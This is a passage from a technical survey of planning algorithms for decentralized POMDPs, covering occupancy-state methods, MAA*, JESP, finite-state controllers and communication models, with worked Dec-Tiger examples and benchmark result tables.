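### Where the exponential cost goes

Each occupancy state stores a probability for every joint history, and each maximisation ranges over every combination of decision rules. The numbers of histories and combinations both grow quickly, even in Dec-Tiger. The table covers the case where both agents have only listened so far. Its last two columns show the effect of merging histories that have the same numbers of left and right sounds.

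| Sounds heard by each agent | Entries | Pairs of decision rules | Entries after merging | Pairs after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 1 | 8 | 81 | 8 | 81 |
| 2 | 32 | 6,561 | 18 | 729 |
| 3 | 128 | 43,046,721 | 32 | 6,561 |
| 4 | 512 | $1.85\times10^{15}$ | 50 | 59,049 |

The first three numbers in the third column multiply to 4,782,969, the number of joint policies for three steps. Dynamic programming lets the planner search the rules for each step separately, but the last search is still enormous. At horizon 5, the final step has $1.85\times10^{15}$ pairs of rules, and the planner has to search them again for each occupancy state it examines.

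Adding agents further increases the number of combinations. Garrido-Merchán counts 6,561 for two agents with four possible private observations and three actions each. For three agents with eight private observations and four actions each, the number is about $2.8\times10^{14}$ for a single step. He concludes that these exact methods are practical when most of what the agents observe is public.

FB-HSVI reduces the computation in two ways. First, it searches for the best combination of rules with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solvers can often rule out large groups of combinations at once, but in the worst case they still have to check every one.

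Second, it shortens the histories. In Dec-Tiger, an agent that heard left and then right has the same beliefs about the tiger and about what its partner heard as an agent that heard right and then left, so merging the two histories loses nothing. Dibangoye and colleagues argued in the 2013 conference version of their paper that such reductions are common, because the histories agents actually experience often lie close to a much simpler structure. When exact merging is not enough, FB-HSVI can keep only the most recent part of each history. Sinha and colleagues point out that this part has to be short, since the number of possible histories still grows exponentially with its length.

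### Choosing one agent's rule at a time

The sequential-move method of Peralez and colleagues splits the search over combinations of rules into one choice per agent. With two agents, the maximum over pairs of rules equals the maximum over the first agent's rules when each is scored by the best result the second agent's rules can achieve with it. The planner can thus fix one agent's rule, then the next agent's, and move on to the next time step when every agent has one. The agents still act simultaneously at run time.

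In the one-state game with the matching actions x, y and z, the sequential planner assigns agent 1's action x a value of 10, because it assumes that agent 2's best rule will follow. It assigns 6 to y and 4 to z, so it chooses x. Improving one agent at a time while the others keep their old policies could instead stop at z, with a reward of 4.

To put this into MDP form, Peralez and colleagues convert the problem into one where the agents take turns. Each original time step becomes $n$ turns, and the state also records the actions already taken in that step. The original state stays the same, and the agents receive no reward or observations, until the last agent acts. They prove that an optimal solution of the converted problem is optimal for the original one, and that its value function is again piecewise linear and convex. The drawback is a longer horizon, since a two-agent problem with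 100 steps becomes one with 200 turns.

The gain comes from the backup, the calculation that picks a rule and updates the value function at one occupancy state. Suppose it is agent $i$'s turn, and take one of the linear functions that represent the future. It determines a number $q(s,\boldsymbol\theta,a_i)$, the expected reward from here on if agent $i$ takes action $a_i$. The value of a rule $d_i$ is a sum with a separate part for each of agent $i$'s local histories, so the planner can choose the best action for each history alone:

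$$d_i(\theta_i)\in\arg\max_{a_i}\sum_{s,\,\boldsymbol\theta_{-i}}\xi(s,\boldsymbol\theta)\,q(s,\boldsymbol\theta,a_i)$$

The sum runs over the states and the other agents' histories $\boldsymbol\theta_{-i}$. The planner repeats this for every stored linear function and keeps the best result. After four sounds in Dec-Tiger, an agent has 16 histories and three actions, so the planner compares 48 numbers for each linear function, even though the agent has $3^{16}=43{,}046{,}721$ decision rules.

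In this way Peralez and colleagues reduce the time for a backup from doubly exponential to polynomial in the size of the occupancy state and the number of linear functions. Both can still be huge, because the number of joint histories grows exponentially with time and an exact value function may need very many linear functions. When agent 1's turn comes in the example, there could be one linear function for each of agent 2's 43 million rules, and comparing 48 numbers for each takes about two billion comparisons. That is far less than $10^{15}$, but the problem is still hard in the worst case, as the NEXP-completeness theorem implies, and the difficulty now lies in the size of the occupancy state and the number of linear functions.

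Their planner avoids storing so many functions by keeping only one current joint policy and a single linear function per turn. It is a version of oSARSA, which Dibangoye and Buffet introduced in 2018 by applying the single-agent learning algorithm SARSA to occupancy states. In each pass, it moves forward from the initial occupancy state, choosing either the best rule under the current function or one from a small portfolio of simple policies. The portfolio contains a random policy, a policy that ignores observations, and one derived from the MDP in which the agents see the state. The planner occasionally accepts a change that lowers the value, to avoid getting stuck, and then updates the linear functions backwards. It approaches an optimal policy in the long run, but there is no guarantee at any particular time.

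### Results with one core and one hour

Peralez and colleagues compared the sequential planner with a version of oSARSA that chooses all agents' rules together by mixed-integer linear programming. Both versions used the same portfolio. Each run had one core of a 1.8 GHz processor, 16 GB of memory and one hour. They also included FB-HSVI, where values were available, and two methods in which each agent learns by itself, advantage actor-critic (A2C) and independent Q-learning (IQL). The table gives the best of three runs for the oSARSA versions and the two learning methods.

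| Problem and horizon | Sequential | Simultaneous | FB-HSVI | A2C | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger, 10 | 15.18 | 15.18 | 15.18 | −0.78 | −1.30 |
| Dec-Tiger, 100 | 170.91 | 169.30 | 170.90 | −184.71 | −165.42 |
| Box pushing, 10 | 224.26 | 219.19 | 223.74 | 54.69 | 223.48 |
| Box pushing, 40 | 941.07 | 918.62 | 636.28 | 236.79 | 283.79 |
| Box pushing, 100 | 2366.21 | 1895.16 | – | 599.97 | 560.16 |
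| Mars rovers, 100 | 255.18 | Out of time | 249.92 | 152.52 | 124.73 |
| Recycling robots, 100 | 308.79 | 308.79 | 308.78 | 308.40 | 308.72 |

The sequential planner has a large advantage in box pushing at long horizons but none in the recycling problem, where the robots hardly depend on each other and even independent learners do well. In Dec-Tiger at horizon 100, the independent learners barely improved on listening at every step and never opening a door, which would earn −200.

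In Dec-Tiger, repeating the three-step plan from above 33 times and then listening once gives $33\times5.19-2\approx169.30$, exactly the value that the simultaneous version found. The sequential planner scored only 1.61 higher. The match also confirms that the two-agent tests used the standard reward table, in which the penalty for two agents opening different doors is 100. The formula that Peralez and colleagues give for larger teams would set it at 90.

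With more than two agents, the simultaneous version often failed to finish. For seven recycling robots, it ran out of time even at horizon 2, while the sequential planner reached 185.50 at horizon 10, about twice the 91.07 of the better independent learner. The sequential planner also ran out of time once the tiger problem had six agents, because the numbers of joint actions and joint observations still grow exponentially with the number of agents.

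Some of its results are clearly not optimal. In the tiger problem with five agents, it scored 3.84 at horizon 4 but −5.43 at horizon 8. Because the problem is symmetric, the agents could earn at least 7.68 by carrying out the four-step plan twice, exchanging left and right the second time if that helps.

The portfolio of heuristic policies also matters a great deal on box pushing, where removing it cut the sequential planner's score at horizon 100 from 2366.21 to 790.68. That is less than half of what the simultaneous version scored with the portfolio. On a small grid problem at the same horizon, removing the portfolio raised the score from 78.37 to 82.14. Because the two versions shared the same heuristics, faster backups explain the gap between them, but faster backups alone do not produce the high scores.

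Sinha and colleagues (2026) give each agent a fixed number of memory states in place of a full history, and their planner improves one agent's policy at a time. The method runs in time polynomial in the size of the model, but it gives up global optimality and guarantees only a joint policy that is person-by-person optimal among policies with that much memory.

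## Searching for joint policies and limiting memory

A planner can also search the joint policies directly, without computing a value function over occupancy states. There are too many joint policies to list when the horizon is longer than a few steps, so the search must either reject most of them without evaluating them or accept a suboptimal policy.

### Building policies from the last step

One can draw a local policy as a tree whose root is the agent's first action. Each possible observation leads to a smaller tree for the remaining steps. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, built these trees backwards from the last step. Each agent starts with its single actions as one-step trees. An exhaustive backup then creates every tree one step longer by combining each action with every possible assignment of existing trees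 to observations. If agent $i$ has $|Q_i|$ trees, the backup produces $|A_i|\,|Q_i|^{|\Omega_i|}$ longer ones. In Dec-Tiger, 3 trees become 27, and then 2,187.

Before each new backup, the planner discards a tree if, at every multi-agent belief (a distribution over states and the partner's remaining plans), some other tree does at least as well. A linear program tests this by finding the belief at which the tree's value exceeds that of the best alternative by the widest margin. If the margin is not positive, the planner discards the tree.

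In Dec-Tiger, some two-step trees start by opening the left door and then respond differently to the two sounds. The sound that follows an opened door is pure noise, so each of these trees is worth the average of two simpler trees that ignore the sound, and at any belief one of the simpler trees is at least as good. This eliminates six of the nine trees that start by opening the left door, and six of the nine that start by opening the right. At most 15 of the 27 trees remain, so the next backup produces at most 675 trees instead of 2,187.

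Discarding some of one agent's trees leaves its partner with fewer plans to allow for, which may make some of the partner's trees useless too. The planner therefore alternates between the agents until it can discard nothing more. Bernstein and colleagues proved that when the agents share a reward, at least one optimal joint policy survives. They tested the method on two nodes that share a broadcast channel, where simultaneous messages collide. A machine with 2 GB of memory ran out of space after three steps without pruning, but with pruning it completed a fourth step and kept only about 1% of the trees.

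The main weakness of working backwards is that the planner has no information about which situations the agents will reach. In Dec-Tiger, it has to keep a tree in which an agent opens the door where it has just heard the tiger. This tree is the best reply to a partner who is about to open the tiger's door, because opening that door together gives −50 and opening different doors gives −100, but no good joint policy leads to this situation.

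In *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs*, Seuken and Zilberstein (2012) limit memory use by keeping a fixed number of policy trees per agent, chosen for their value at beliefs that simple heuristic policies reach. The method can handle very long horizons but does not guarantee an optimal result.

### Searching from the first step

Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein (2012), in *MAA\**, an algorithm that dates from 2005, search in the other direction. Multi-agent A\* (MAA\*) adapts A\*, a standard method for finding shortest paths, and starts from the known starting distribution. Each node of its search is a partial joint policy $\varphi$, which contains all agents' decision rules for the first few steps. The node's score is

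$$F(\varphi)=V(\varphi)+H(\varphi)$$

where $V(\varphi)$ is the expected reward over the steps already decided and $H(\varphi)$ is an estimate for the remaining ones. The estimate must be *admissible*, meaning that it is never too low. The planner repeatedly takes the node with the highest score and extends it with every combination of decision rules for the next step. Once a complete joint policy is worth at least as much as the score of every unexplored node, it must be optimal.

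A simple admissible estimate assumes that the agents will see the state from now on, which makes the rest of the problem an MDP. A tighter estimate assumes only that they will share all their observations, which makes the rest of the problem a POMDP. The table shows the scores for two-step Dec-Tiger after the first joint action.

| First joint action | $V$ | $F$ with MDP estimate | $F$ with POMDP estimate |
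|---|---|---|---|
| Both listen | −2 | 18 | 10.8 |
| Both open the same door | −15 | 5 | −17 |
| One listens, the other opens a door | −46 | −26 | −48 |
| They open different doors | −100 | −80 | −102 |

With the MDP estimate, the planner first extends "both listen" in all 81 possible ways and finds a best result of −4. The two joint actions that open the same door have an estimate of 5, which is higher than −4, so the planner must extend them too. Their best result is −17. All remaining scores are below −4, so the search stops. It has evaluated $9+3\times81=252$ partial and complete policies, the number that Szer and colleagues report, whereas a full list contains 729 complete policies. The POMDP estimate would rule out opening a door immediately and reduce the number evaluated to 90, but POMDP values take longer to compute.

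At horizon 3, the search with the MDP estimate evaluated 105,228 of 4.8 million policies. At horizon 4, it found the optimal value of 4.80 after 944,512,102 evaluations, about one for every 218,000 joint policies. The horizon-4 runs took up to several hours. Nearly all the work was in the last step. By then each agent has heard one of eight sequences, so every three-step partial policy has 43,046,721 extensions, and extending 22 partial policies would account for the whole total. Szer and colleagues also ran MAA\* on the shorter remaining problem to get a tighter estimate, but this saved only 7% of the evaluations at horizon 4.

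### Merging histories and taking smaller steps

*Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Amato, 2014) reduced the number of extensions by merging equivalent histories, as FB-HSVI also does. Two local histories are equivalent if they give the agent the same joint distribution over the state and the other agents' histories. If the same observation follows two equivalent histories, the longer histories are equivalent too. The planner can therefore extend the merged groups without going back to the full list of histories.

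Oliehoek and colleagues added incremental expansion for problems with few equivalent histories. The planner generates a node's extensions only as the search needs them, so it never creates most of the unpromising ones.

Koops, Jansen and colleagues (2023) made each step of the search smaller in *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A\*, for Dec-POMDPs*. Their exact planner, RS-MAA\*, chooses an action for one history of one agent at a time. In Dec-Tiger, each node then has three extensions instead of up to 43 million, and after three sounds the planner makes 16 such choices to complete both agents' decision rules. The number of complete policies is unchanged, but the planner can now rule out millions of them at once by rejecting one poor early choice. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) extends this search to teams that sometimes share their information.

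Even with small steps, the number of histories still grows exponentially. In tests for a later paper, RS-MAA\* could bound the optimal value only up to horizon 10 in box pushing and horizon 6 in a small grid problem.

### Longer horizons without a guarantee

*Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A\** (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) splits the task between two programs. One searches for a good joint policy, and the other computes an upper bound on the value any joint policy can achieve. The policy found can fall short of the optimum by at most the difference between its value and that bound.

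The policy search considers only policies that depend on a *sliding window* of the most recent observations, up to three in the experiments. It merges windows when this causes no further loss and limits how many partial policies it explores at each time step. To make sure it reaches a complete policy, it discards partial policies that have fallen too far behind. It estimates future reward by treating the next few steps as a Dec-POMDP and using MDP values or the maximum possible reward for the rest. The estimate can be loose because it only has to rank good partial policies above bad ones.

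The upper bound comes from assuming that the agents periodically learn the state. The planner solves a short Dec-POMDP, reveals the state, solves another short problem from that state, and so on. The extra information makes the result an upper bound. The bound is manageable to compute because each new stretch starts from one of a finite number of known states, so the planner can reuse its solutions. To tighten the bound, Koops and colleagues let the agents pool their observations one step before the state is revealed, so they must take one action without knowing the state.

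| Problem and horizon | Policy found | Best upper bound | Bound if agents always see the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing, 20 | 475.0 | 476.4 | 511.1 |
| Box pushing, 50 | 1209.8 | 1218.4 | 1306.2 |
| Box pushing, 100 | 2433.5 | 2453.4 | 2628.1 |
| Mars rovers, 100 | 234.1 | 265.7 | 289.0 |
| Dec-Tiger, 100 | 170.9 | 206.4 | 2000 |

The box-pushing policies are within 1% of the bound at all three horizons, so little room for improvement remains. At horizon 100, the policy also beats the one from Peralez and colleagues' sequential planner. In Dec-Tiger, the policy is 17% below the bound, and the optimum could be anywhere between the two. Better policies with a window of four observations are known at horizon 50, but the search cannot find them among so many candidates. For the Mars rovers, FB-HSVI had already done better.

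### Improving one agent's policy at a time

Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP), introduced by Nair and colleagues in 2003, starts from a random joint policy. It holds all but one agent's policy fixed and replaces the remaining policy with the best response to the others. It repeats this for each agent in turn until no agent's policy changes.

With the others' policies fixed, the remaining agent faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state includes their histories, so single-agent dynamic programming can compute its best reply. In Dec-Tiger, this method took about 30 seconds at horizon 7 on a 2003 computer, while a version of JESP that listed every local policy took over five minutes at horizon 3. Updating the agents' policies in turn never lowers the team's value, and there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the process must stop. The result is person-by-person optimal,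 but it may be far from the best joint policy.

Sinha and colleagues show this with a one-step game in which both agents receive the reward in the table:

| | Agent 2: a | Agent 2: b |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: a | 2 | −10 |
| Agent 1: b | −10 | 6 |

Suppose both agents initially choose a with probability 0.9. For agent 1, action a has an expected reward of $0.9\times2-0.1\times10=0.8$ and action b has an expected reward of $-0.9\times10+0.1\times6=-8.4$, so it chooses a. Agent 2 then does the same, and the search stops with a reward of 2. If either agent alone switched to b, the reward would fall to −10, and this would still be true if the reward for both choosing b were raised from 6 to 6 million. Agent 1 would choose b only if agent 2's initial probability of choosing a were below 4/7, so the random starting point determines whether the team ends up with 2 or 6.

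The same thing happens in the variant of Dec-Tiger where opening the right-hand door together carries no penalty. The best joint policy over two steps has a value of 20, but Nair and colleagues found that JESP sometimes stopped at a worse one. Listening twice, for example, has a value of −4 and is person-by-person optimal, because an agent that opens a door alone without evidence averages −46. JESP found the optimum when restarted from other random policies. Restarts are less dependable in large problems, where few starting points may lead to the best policy.

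### Policies with a fixed amount of memory

Even one best reply can take up too much space, because a policy tree needs an action for every possible sequence of observations. A *finite-state controller* avoids this by giving the agent a fixed set of memory states. As *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) defines it, a deterministic controller consists of

$$\langle N,\ \psi:N\to A,\ \eta:N\times\Omega\to N,\ n^0\rangle$$

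where $N$ is the set of memory states, $\psi$ gives the action for each one, $\eta$ gives the next memory state after each observation, and $n^0$ is the starting one.

In Dec-Tiger, six memory states are enough to repeat the optimal three-step plan forever. The agent listens in the starting state, moves to "heard left" or "heard right", and listens again. If the two sounds match, it moves to one of two door-opening states and opens the door opposite the sound. If they differ, it moves to a third state and listens. From any of these three states, it returns to the start. By comparison, a policy tree for 99 steps has $2^{99}-1$ entries.

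*Solving infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs using Finite State Controllers within JESP* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) uses such controllers to apply JESP to processes that never end. If the partner follows a fixed controller, the other agent only needs to track the state and the partner's memory state. With the six-state controller in Dec-Tiger, this gives $2\times6=12$ hidden states, however long the process runs.

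Randomisation can help agents with limited memory, although it never helps agents that remember everything. Suppose an agent sees nothing and has to press button A and then button B. If its controller has only one memory state and is deterministic, it will press the same button forever. A controller with one memory state that chooses at random will eventually press A and then B.

Choosing the number of memory states is also difficult, since a small controller may be unable to store the information that matters. Amato and Zilberstein suggest remembering selected attributes of the history instead, and report better results on a range of problems. In Dec-Tiger, a natural attribute would be the number of sounds from the left minus the number from the right since a door was last due to open.

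### Optimistic best replies

In April 2026, Sinha and colleagues combined limited memory with a version of best response that is less likely to stop at a poor joint policy. Each agent has a fixed number of memory states. It chooses an action and its next memory state based on its latest observation, its current memory state, and the time step. Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration (RS-CPI), as the method is called, makes two changes to ordinary best response.

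The first change is to replace the expected reward with

$$\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda X}\big],\qquad\lambda>0$$

where $X$ is the uncertain reward. The exponential gives extra weight to high rewards, even unlikely ones. In the two-by-two game with $\lambda=1$, action a is now worth about 1.9 to agent 1 and action b about 3.7, even though agent 2 still chooses a 90% of the time. Agent 1 therefore switches to b, agent 2 follows, and the team earns 6. Any $\lambda$ above about 0.55 is enough for this. The planner gradually lowers $\lambda$ to zero, so that by the end it is maximising the ordinary expected reward.

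Optimism helps in this game because the unlikely reward depends on the partner, whose policy the planner can change next. But the formula gives the same extra weight to a reward that is unlikely because of chance, which no change of policy can make more likely. The formula can therefore favour a bad gamble early in the search, and lowering $\lambda$ later may be too late to undo the effect on the other agents' policies.

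The second change is to mix the old decision rule with the new one instead of replacing it. Full replacement makes an agent's rule deterministic, so some combinations of states and memories may never occur, and the planner then cannot determine which actions would be good in them. Mixing keeps these combinations possible.

Each round starts with a forward pass that computes the probability of every combination of state, observations and memory states at each time step. The planner then works backwards, using these probabilities to improve each agent's rule at each step. The planner's tables do not contain histories, so for a fixed number of agents the running time is polynomial in the size of the model and the number of memory states. However, each additional agent multiplies the size of the tables.

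For a fixed $\lambda$ and a fixed mixing rate, the value converges to a point where no agent can improve it by changing its decision rule at any single time step. This is weaker than person-by-person optimality, because an agent might still gain by changing its rules at several steps together. For example, an agent gains nothing by storing a sound in memory unless a later rule uses it, or by consulting memory unless an earlier rule has stored something there. This may explain why, without mixing, the two-memory version of Dec-Tiger always ended with both agents listening at every step, which gives −200 at horizon 100.

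The table shows the scores for different amounts of memory at horizon 100. The last column gives the better of the results from FB-HSVI and the sliding-window search of Koops and colleagues.

| Problem | 1 memory state | 2 | 3 | 4 | Planners that use histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | −123.01 | 120.30 | 145.14 | 152.04 | 170.9 |
| Box pushing | 2228.57 | 2352.18 | 2410.70 | 2421.33 | 2433.5 |
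| Mars rovers | 252.63 | 251.95 | 253.93 | – | 249.9 |

Sinha and colleagues tuned RS-CPI separately for each problem and reported the best of five random starts. They conclude that more memory improves performance, and the improvement from one to two memory states in Dec-Tiger is clearly real. But most of the remaining gap in Dec-Tiger comes from the search. Two memory states are enough to carry out the three-step plan, because the agent only has to remember the first sound until the second arrives. Repeating that plan earns about 169, far more than the 120.30 that RS-CPI found. At horizons 6 and 9, RS-CPI did match the value of repeating the plan, with 10.38 and 15.57.

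At horizon 50 in Dec-Tiger, RS-CPI scored higher with three memory states (71.64) than with four (69.71), although four can do everything that three can. A long record of observations is not always better than a small memory either. At horizon 20, RS-CPI with three memory states scored 31.58, above both FB-HSVI (28.75) and the sliding-window search (29.12). A memory state can preserve an important fact for many steps, while a sliding window keeps only the last few observations.

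### What the benchmarks measure

Box pushing has vastly more joint policies than Dec-Tiger, but it is easier than this difference suggests. Most of its joint policies differ only in how the robots respond to old observations, and the robots can ignore almost all of these observations with little loss in score. Robots with a single memory state, which respond only to the time step and what they currently see, earn 92% of the best known score at horizon 100.

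Sinha and colleagues trace one such policy. The robots start at opposite sides of the area, facing each other. Each sees an empty square and moves forward. Each then sees the other robot, turns towards the large box and pushes it, and the problem resets. If one robot's first move fails, it still sees an empty square at the second step. It then turns, finds a small box and pushes that for a smaller reward, which also resets the problem. The time step partly substitutes for memory here, letting the robot respond to the same empty square by moving at the first step and turning at the second, which a one-state controller without a clock could not do.

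These results weaken some claims of progress. Reaching horizon 100 in box pushing does not show that a planner can handle long histories, because the agents there need hardly any history. Similarly, the policies within 1% of the upper bound are nearly optimal for box pushing, but the sliding window used to find them would fail in a problem where the agents must remember something for ten steps. The number of joint policies is also a poor measure of difficulty, although Sinha and colleagues used it to select their benchmarks. They call for new benchmarks that require more memory.

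They also suggest that the large benchmarks are easier than they look, but their results only partly support this. With either optimism or mixing removed, their method never scored above 772 in box pushing at horizon 100, compared with 2352.18 with both. The score of Peralez and colleagues' planner fell similarly without its portfolio of heuristic policies. In box pushing, then, the difficulty is getting both robots to commit to the large box, as in the two-by-two game. A high score there is evidence that a planner can avoid poor joint policies. Researchers could show how much the score also depends on memory by publishing the best result with one memory state alongside it.

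## What communication changes

If agents could tell one another everything they observe, they would all have the same information, and planning for them would again be a single-agent problem. Real channels can use up resources, delay messages, carry them in only one direction, or fail, and each of these limits brings back part of the difficulty of planning for agents with separate information.

### Free and instant sharing

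*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) proved that agents can do no better than to share every observation when each can broadcast its latest one at every step, with no reward penalty, and the others receive it before anyone acts. Under any other joint policy, the agents might stay silent, lie or send summaries. Agents that hear everything can work out which messages that policy would have produced and take the same actions, so full sharing never earns less.

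Agents that know all the observations hold the same belief about the state. Their problem is then a single POMDP with joint actions, joint observations, and the same transitions and rewards as before. Each agent computes the best joint action and carries out its own part, using a convention to break ties. If the observations together reveal the state, the POMDP becomes an MDP.

In Dec-Tiger with two steps, agents that cannot talk earn at most −4, by listening twice. Agents that compare sounds after the first step find with probability 0.745 that they agree. The tiger is then on that side with probability 0.97, and opening the other door together is worth about 17.9. If they disagree, they listen again. The total is

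$$-2+0.745\times17.9-0.255\times2\approx10.8$$

With three steps, free sharing gives 13.0 and silence gives 5.19. The gain from sharing falls from 14.8 to 7.8 because agents that can listen twice often reach the same conclusion without talking.

Free sharing does not make planning for a large team easy. Spaan, Gordon and Vlassis (2006) point out in *Decentralized Planning under Uncertainty for Teams of Communicating Agents* that the description of the resulting POMDP still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

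### Paying for messages

Pynadath and Tambe's model, the COM-MTDP, splits each time step into two stages. The agents first receive their observations and choose messages $\boldsymbol\sigma$, then update what they know and choose actions $\mathbf a$. The reward is the sum $R_A(s,\mathbf a)+R_\Sigma(s,\boldsymbol\sigma)$. Because $R_\Sigma$ is never positive, a message can increase the total reward only by improving later actions.

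Goldman and Zilberstein's *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Agents* uses a similar model, the Dec-POMDP-Com, which extends the Dec-POMDP with a set of messages and a cost for each. Staying silent has no cost. The paper focuses on joint exchanges, in which one agent's decision to communicate makes both agents reveal their information and the team incurs the cost once.

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* proves that when every message in a Dec-MDP carries the same penalty, the agents need to send only their latest observations, because these together reveal the state. The result does not hold when shorter messages carry a smaller penalty. A robot might then do better to send one of its two coordinates, or only its distance from a known landmark. The result also does not hold in Dec-Tiger, where the latest sounds leave the state uncertain and the agents should share every sound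 they have heard since their last exchange.

Spaan and colleagues let the planner decide even what messages mean. In one of their examples, two agents must meet at whichever of two places is "heaven", and an agent can find out which it is only by visiting a priest. Suppose the team earns 10 for meeting in heaven and loses 2 for each visit and 1 for each message. If both agents visit the priest, the team earns 6. If one visits and reports the answer, it earns 7. If the agents agree that silence at the appointed time means heaven is on the left, the informed agent has to send a message only half the time, and the team averages 7.5.

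### What a message is worth

An agent with local history $h_i$ at time $t_0$ can decide whether to send a message by comparing two expected totals:

$$\Delta=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge t_0}R_t\,\Big|\,h_i,\text{ send}\Big]-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge t_0}R_t\,\Big|\,h_i,\text{ stay silent}\Big]$$

The message is worth sending if $\Delta$ is positive. Pynadath and Tambe work this out for the first agent to learn that the team has reached its goal. If it stays silent, its partners may keep working unnecessarily, so it should send the message when the expected waste exceeds the penalty for sending it.

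Pynadath and Tambe compare this rule with two earlier teamwork systems. Agents in Jennings's system always announce success. Tambe's STEAM multiplies the probability that the partners don't know about the success by a fixed penalty for poor coordination, and sends the message if the product exceeds the message cost. With a probability of 0.3, a penalty of 10 and a message cost of 2, the product is 3 and the agent sends the message. Because the penalty is fixed, the agent would also send it with one step left, when its partners had little time to waste. Pynadath and Tambe found that STEAM communicates too much in a significant range of problems. Their own rule is more accurate but much slower to compute, because it sums over all sequences of states and observations.

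Even an exact $\Delta$ can mislead, because it compares sending now with never sending. In three-step Dec-Tiger, suppose that an exchange of all sounds so far costs 3:

| Plan | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Never exchange | 5.19 |
| Exchange after the first sound only | 8.82 − 3 = 5.82 |
| Exchange after the second sound only | 13.02 − 3 = 10.02 |

Agents following a greedy rule exchange observations after the first sound, because exchanging then has a value of 5.82 and not exchanging has a value of 5.19. If the sounds disagree, they give up more reward to exchange again one step later. Their total is 8.83. Agents that wait for the second sound earn 10.02, because a single exchange then shares all four sounds in time for the last decision.

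Goldman and Zilberstein tested a greedy rule on two robots that try to meet on a grid. Each robot knows its own position, and each move succeeds with probability $P$. The robots head for the midpoint between their last known positions, and an exchange lets them choose a new midpoint. The planner evaluates each possible time for an exchange as if no other exchange would happen, and recalculates after each exchange. Goldman and Zilberstein describe the chosen time both as the earliest at which one exchange is better than none and as the best time for a single exchange, but the tiger example shows that these can differ.

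With $P=0.2$ and penalties of 1 per step and 0.1 per exchange, the greedy robots averaged −63.8, compared with −104.9 for silent robots and −62.9 for robots that talked at every step without penalty. The greedy robots used about 21 exchanges, while those that talked without penalty used 31. When the penalty per exchange was 1 and moves usually succeeded ($P=0.8$), the greedy rule scored −21.3, worse than the −21.05 of a simple rule under which the robots talk when one of them gets close to the meeting point. However, the distance that triggers talking had to be tuned by experiment, and with a badly chosen distance the simple rule did worse than the greedy one.

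Backward induction computes the value of later exchanges before earlier ones, so it doesn't have to compare talking now with never talking, as the greedy rule does. Goldman and Zilberstein's version finds the best times to talk, given that the robots always head for the midpoint. It requires every change of state to bring the team closer to its goal. In a separate test with a time limit, $P=0.8$ and a penalty of 0.1 per exchange, it scored −20.57 and the greedy rule scored −20.71, so planning further ahead gained little at this small penalty.

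### Why the worst case stays as hard

Pynadath and Tambe classify finite-horizon planning by the cost of messages and by what the agents observe:

| Messages | Observations together reveal the state | They do not |
|---|---|---|
| None | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Any cost | NEXP-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Free | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |

*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* likewise concludes that communication leaves the worst-case complexity of the classes it studies unchanged. This is compatible with the collapse to a POMDP because the cost of a message is part of the problem's input. In some inputs, that cost is so high that sending a message is never worthwhile, and the team then faces the original problem without communication. A method that handled every cost efficiently would have to solve those cases efficiently too.

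Adding messages cannot make the Dec-MDP harder to solve either. The planner can add one bit to the state to mark whether each step is for talking or acting. Sending an observation then becomes an ordinary action and receiving one an ordinary observation, so the result is another Dec-MDP of similar size.

Good approximate plans are easier to find when the penalty for communicating is small. If a full exchange reduces the team's reward by $c$, sharing at each of $h$ steps reduces it by at most $ch$ in total. No team can do better than one that communicates without penalty, so the POMDP solution with constant sharing is at most $ch$ below the optimum. With $c=0.1$ and ten steps, that is a loss of at most 1. The bound is not very informative when the penalty for an exchange is about as large as its benefit, and the planner then has to decide which exchanges to make.

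### Sharing late

When communication is delayed by $K$ steps, every agent knows the joint history up to $K$ steps ago and only its own history since then. The shared history gives a joint belief about the state $K$ steps ago. A planner can use the common-information approach, choosing for each agent a rule that maps its recent private observations to actions.

In Dec-Tiger, a one-step delay makes sharing useless at horizon 2, because each agent receives the other's first sound after the last decision. At horizon 3, the agents know each other's first sounds when they make the last decision, so sharing raises the value from 5.19 to 8.82. With a two-step delay, sharing would be useless at horizon 3 as well.

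Planning takes much more computation as $K$ grows. An agent in Dec-Tiger with $K$ private sounds has $3^{2^K}$ decision rules, which is 9 for a one-step delay but 43,046,721 for a four-step delay. This number does not grow with the horizon, so a short delay remains manageable in a long process.

In *Transition-Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues describe the same pattern in earlier work by others. Hsu and Marcus gave a tractable algorithm for agents that share state information at every step with a one-step delay. Ooi and Wornell studied agents that share it every $K$ steps, and the state space of their dynamic program grows doubly exponentially with $K$.

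### Sharing in one direction

Sometimes information flows only one way, as in a platoon of self-driving vehicles where each vehicle can pass its data to the one behind it. In *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs*, Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) study such chains, where agent 2 sees everything agent 1 observes and does, agent 3 knows everything agent 2 knows, and so on.

Suppose agent 2 in Dec-Tiger hears both agents' sounds while agent 1 hears only its own. With two steps, both agents listen first. If agent 1 hears the tiger on the left, it then opens the right-hand door. Agent 2 uses agent 1's sound mainly to predict this choice, and does best to open the same door even if its own sound came from the right. In that case the evidence is balanced, but opening the door together has an expected reward of −15, compared with −46 if agent 1 opens it alone. The pair's expected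 total reward over the two steps is $-2+9.5=7.5$.

| What the agents share | Value, 2 steps | Value, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −4 | 5.19 |
| All sounds, one step late | −4 | 8.82 |
| Agent 1's sounds only, at once | 7.5 | 10.27 |
| All sounds, at once | 10.82 | 13.02 |

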